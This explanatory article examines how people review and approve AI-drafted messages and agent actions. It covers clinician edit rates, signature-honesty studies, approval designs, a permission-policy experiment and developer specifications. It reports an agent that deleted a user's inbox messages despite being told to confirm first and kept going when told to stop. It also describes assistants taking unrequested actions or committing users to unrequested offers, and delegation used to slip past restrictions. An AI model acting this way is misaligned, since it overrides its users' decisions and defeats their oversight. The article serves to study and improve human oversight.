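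Hospital staff are much less accepting of AI drafts when they write to patients. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages. They started from the AI draft in 529 of them, but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 227, about a quarter of all the messages they sent. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise reports that use of such drafts was low in real clinics and that nearly all of the drafts needed edits.

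Doctors changed less when the AI wrote up a visit for the medical record. They changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 of 960 notes untouched, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. One doctor changed 2% of the words on average and another 69%. These notes were based on a conversation the doctor had just had, so they may have needed less correction than a reply to a patient.

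Edits are only a rough measure of attention, because a careful reader may find nothing to change. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of email replies on phones, participants built 30% of their emails entirely from AI suggestions and made no edits afterwards. But they had chosen those suggestions while composing the email, and they spent a median of 6.9 minutes on each email task, including time to give feedback. Review can work well when people have the time and knowledge for it. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

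### Would a proper signature help?

People might take approval more seriously if it were more ceremonial. In 2015, Eileen Chou of the University of Virginia reported seven studies in which common electronic signatures did not curb dishonesty the way handwritten ones did. Her paper, *What's in a name?*, attributes the difference to typed names and similar signatures evoking too little "self-presence".

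Pacific Standard's *The Problem With E-Signatures* describes the first study. Fifty-eight students each rolled a 12-sided die twice in private and reported the total, which determined how many raffle tickets they received. Beforehand, they all signed a statement that their information would be valid, half by hand and half by typing their names on a laptop. Honest totals should average 13. Goedert, Nolan and Algrim's *What's a Signature Worth?* gives the averages as 12.89 for handwritten signatures and 14.97 for typed ones. Only the typed group's average differed significantly from 13.

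That is weaker than a significant difference between the two groups. Using the published averages, standard deviations and group sizes (28 and 31, implied by the reported tests):

t = (14.97 − 12.89) / √(3.98²/28 + 5.05²/31) ≈ 1.8

This gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The students who typed their names also used a laptop for the study, so the device may have affected the result as well as the signature. Chou's other studies found results in the same direction, so chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

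A more famous finding about signatures failed to replicate. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people are more honest when they sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Governments tried to use the idea, and one local government spent six months and $15,000 of labour on the change. In 2020, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues reported six studies with 5,794 participants in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* and found no benefit from signing at the top. Shu and her four original colleagues were all co-authors of the 2020 paper.

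The original paper included a field experiment in which insurance customers reported their cars' mileage. In 2021, the research blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that the data were fabricated. In the data, as many customers had driven 40,000 miles as 1,000, nobody had driven more than 50,000, and the new odometer readings showed no sign of rounding. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, according to Many Co-Authors' *Living #100*.

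One of the studies by Kristal and colleagues used much the same dice game as Chou's, and all groups over-reported their rolls. The study didn't directly test Chou's claim about typed and handwritten signatures. Chou may be right, but the experiments measured honesty about dice rolls, not whether people had read what they signed. The tenant could sign her email with a stylus, feel more personally involved, and still overlook the offer.

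### Five ways to ask for approval

Approval designs support different conditions of real ownership, and a tool can combine several of them.

| Design | What it can support | How it can fail | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click on the finished draft | The power to stop or change it | The click becomes a habit | Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command |
| A summary of commitments | Knowing what the message promises | The summary misses a promise, or replaces reading | Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but 3% of single actions |
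| A question the sender must answer | Endorsement, and sometimes reasons | The sender clicks through or invents a reason | ResQ tested questions before drafting, not at approval |
| Delayed sending with undo | The power to change it for a little longer | Nothing prompts a second look | A recommendation to show whether an action is reversible |
| Standing permission | The power to set limits beforehand | The sender never sees the words | Yan's experiment, below |

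The difference between plans and single actions suggests that people engage more with a short account of what is about to happen. But plans may also give people more to disagree with, so the figures don't show that a summary would make someone sending an email more attentive. A summary of the tenant's email could have three lines: refuses Thursday, proposes Tuesday, offers to discuss sharing the cost. The last line should note that the tenant didn't ask for this offer. If the same model writes both the email and the summary, it may treat the offer as a courtesy and fail to flag it.

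A required question would make the sender decide about the offer separately from the rest of the email. "Do you want to offer to share the cost?" is better than "Why are you offering to share the cost?", because the choice blindness experiments showed how readily people produce reasons for something they didn't choose. The tool should not preselect an answer. Didion and colleagues found that people can judge that they caused a result without showing signs of having felt that they caused it. A question at least gives the sender a chance to make that judgement while she can still change the email.

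Undo is useful for slips that people notice straight away. Gmail, for example, lets users cancel a message for up to 30 seconds after sending it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show how recoverable an action is, so that people can consider this before approving it. But someone who never noticed an offer in an email to her landlord has no reason to press Undo, and once the landlord has read the email, she can only send a correction.

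A stop button must also work whether or not the assistant cooperates. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

Yan's experiment tested standing permission. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and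 reading private information.

| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Approved the public post when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, every time | 59.6% | 18.0 | 7 of 34 |
| Model, then participant | 53.9% | 10.0 | 13 of 44 |
| Participant's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 15 of 31 |

Participants who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at the time. All three groups reported a high sense of control, although they blocked quite different amounts.

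Some approvals may have been real endorsements. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they could easily have thought helpful. Yan also assigned the later recruits only to the group with rules, so the comparison is not fully randomised, and the difference from the group that used a model was not reliable after correction for multiple tests. Still, the results don't support the idea that writing one's own rules is enough, and a rule such as "Ask me before sending anything" protects the tenant only if she reads what the assistant then asks.

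### When two assistants write to each other

Suppose the tenant and the landlord both let assistants handle routine mail. His assistant proposes Thursday. Hers refuses, suggests Tuesday and offers to discuss the cost. His replies that half each would be fair, and hers accepts. That evening, both people receive a note saying they have agreed to split the plumber's bill. She assumes he demanded the split, and he assumes she offered it.

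*Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem among colleagues whose agents reword ideas, reconcile positions and draft shared documents. A worker may have "procedural ownership" of a text because she prompted, reviewed and accepted it, yet be unable to defend it when challenged. The tenant and landlord have even less ownership, since neither reviewed anything. The paper calls the general condition "contribution dissolution", in which it becomes unclear who contributed what and who should answer for it.

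They doubt that better records would solve this problem, because a log shows what an agent produced but not whether a person used judgement in approving it. They planned a workshop in which groups would receive a finished report, its drafts and a complete log, and would be asked who came up with the central framing and who should answer for an error. They predict that the log will not settle these questions. Their paper is a proposal and contains no results.

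A record of the exchange would help the tenant by showing which assistant first mentioned money, but it would not show that either person wanted the deal. The tenant and landlord are still answerable to each other for what they let their assistants do, but neither can give reasons for the half share. One remedy would be to let assistants exchange dates and facts freely but keep every promise provisional until a person confirms it. Each message could then show which promises its sender had confirmed, so that the landlord's assistant would not treat an unconfirmed offer as the tenant's decision.

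### What developers tell assistants to do

Approval prompts in current products vary a good deal. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists ChatGPT Actions and the default setting of the AI agent Manus among systems that show the prompt "Allow this action?" with no context, so users have to guess. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that the programming tools Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish approving one action from granting permission for a session or longer.

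Anthropic is moving away from approval prompts. On 22 October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones while Claude looks for another approach. In the coding study, the check caught 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

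A check like this could suit email in one respect, because in Claude Code it targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. But the offer to share the plumber's bill is not dangerous, and many tenants would gladly make it. This tenant would refuse, but the software could not detect that without having asked her.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, addresses the difference between predicting a decision and having one. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

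*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. So even if an assistant correctly predicts that the tenant would agree to share the cost, it still doesn't have her agreement. Mowshowitz also reports a new rule against using delegation to get around restrictions. Under this rule, an assistant that isn't allowed to offer money should not prompt the landlord's assistant to suggest it.

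Other guidance is harder to apply. Under OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, models acting for users should fill in missing details while carefully controlling real-world side effects. An assistant could see the offer as a detail that makes a refusal polite, but to the tenant it is a side effect. The October version expands the guidance on side effects but also makes it a default that users can override. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

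According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's equivalent document, its constitution for Claude, relies more on character and virtue than on rules of action. With either approach, the sender depends on the model to recognise which sentences matter to her.

### A proposed rule for how much to review

The following rule is a proposal, and nobody has tested it. It starts from the idea that a review is worth its cost, *c*, when:

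p × q × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the draft contains something the sender would refuse to say, *q* is the chance that the review catches it, and *L* is the loss if it is sent, allowing for what she could later correct.

Suppose the plumber's bill is £120, so paying half would cost the tenant £60. If one draft in twenty contains an unwanted promise to pay half, and she catches 80% of them by reading carefully, reading saves her £2.40 per draft on average (0.05 × 0.8 × 60), which is well worth a minute of her time. If she clicks out of habit and catches only 5%, she saves 15 pence. For a message confirming a dental appointment, with a 1% chance of a £5 mistake, even careful reading saves only 4 pence. These figures are invented, but they show why asking her to approve everything can be self-defeating. If the extra prompts lower *q*, the share of errors she catches, they make the important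 reviews less valuable.

Nobody will do this sum for each email, so a tool could use four broad categories.

| | Easy to put right | Hard to put right |
|---|---|---|
| **Little at stake** | Standing permission within set limits, and a daily list of what went out (confirming an appointment) | One reading, then a delay with undo (an invitation to forty people) |
| **A lot at stake** | A summary of commitments, with a question about each one the sender did not request (the tenant's email) | A full reading, the same questions, and a longer delay (notice to end a tenancy) |

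A message would move into the bottom row if it contained any promise, refusal or claim of fact that the sender did not supply. If she did not answer a question about a promise, the tool would remove the promise and show her the shorter email.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar system for agents' actions. It classifies them by reversibility and impact, blocks some, allows others and refers the rest to a person. Classification is the weak point of both systems. When Yan simulated a rule forbidding a certain kind of action, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked. Courtesies and concessions may be even harder to tell apart.

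Under the rule, the tenant would see one question before her email was sent: "The draft offers to discuss sharing the plumber's cost. Do you want to offer this?" She could still say yes without thinking, but if she ignored the question, the email would go to the landlord without the offer and mention only Tuesday and the tap.
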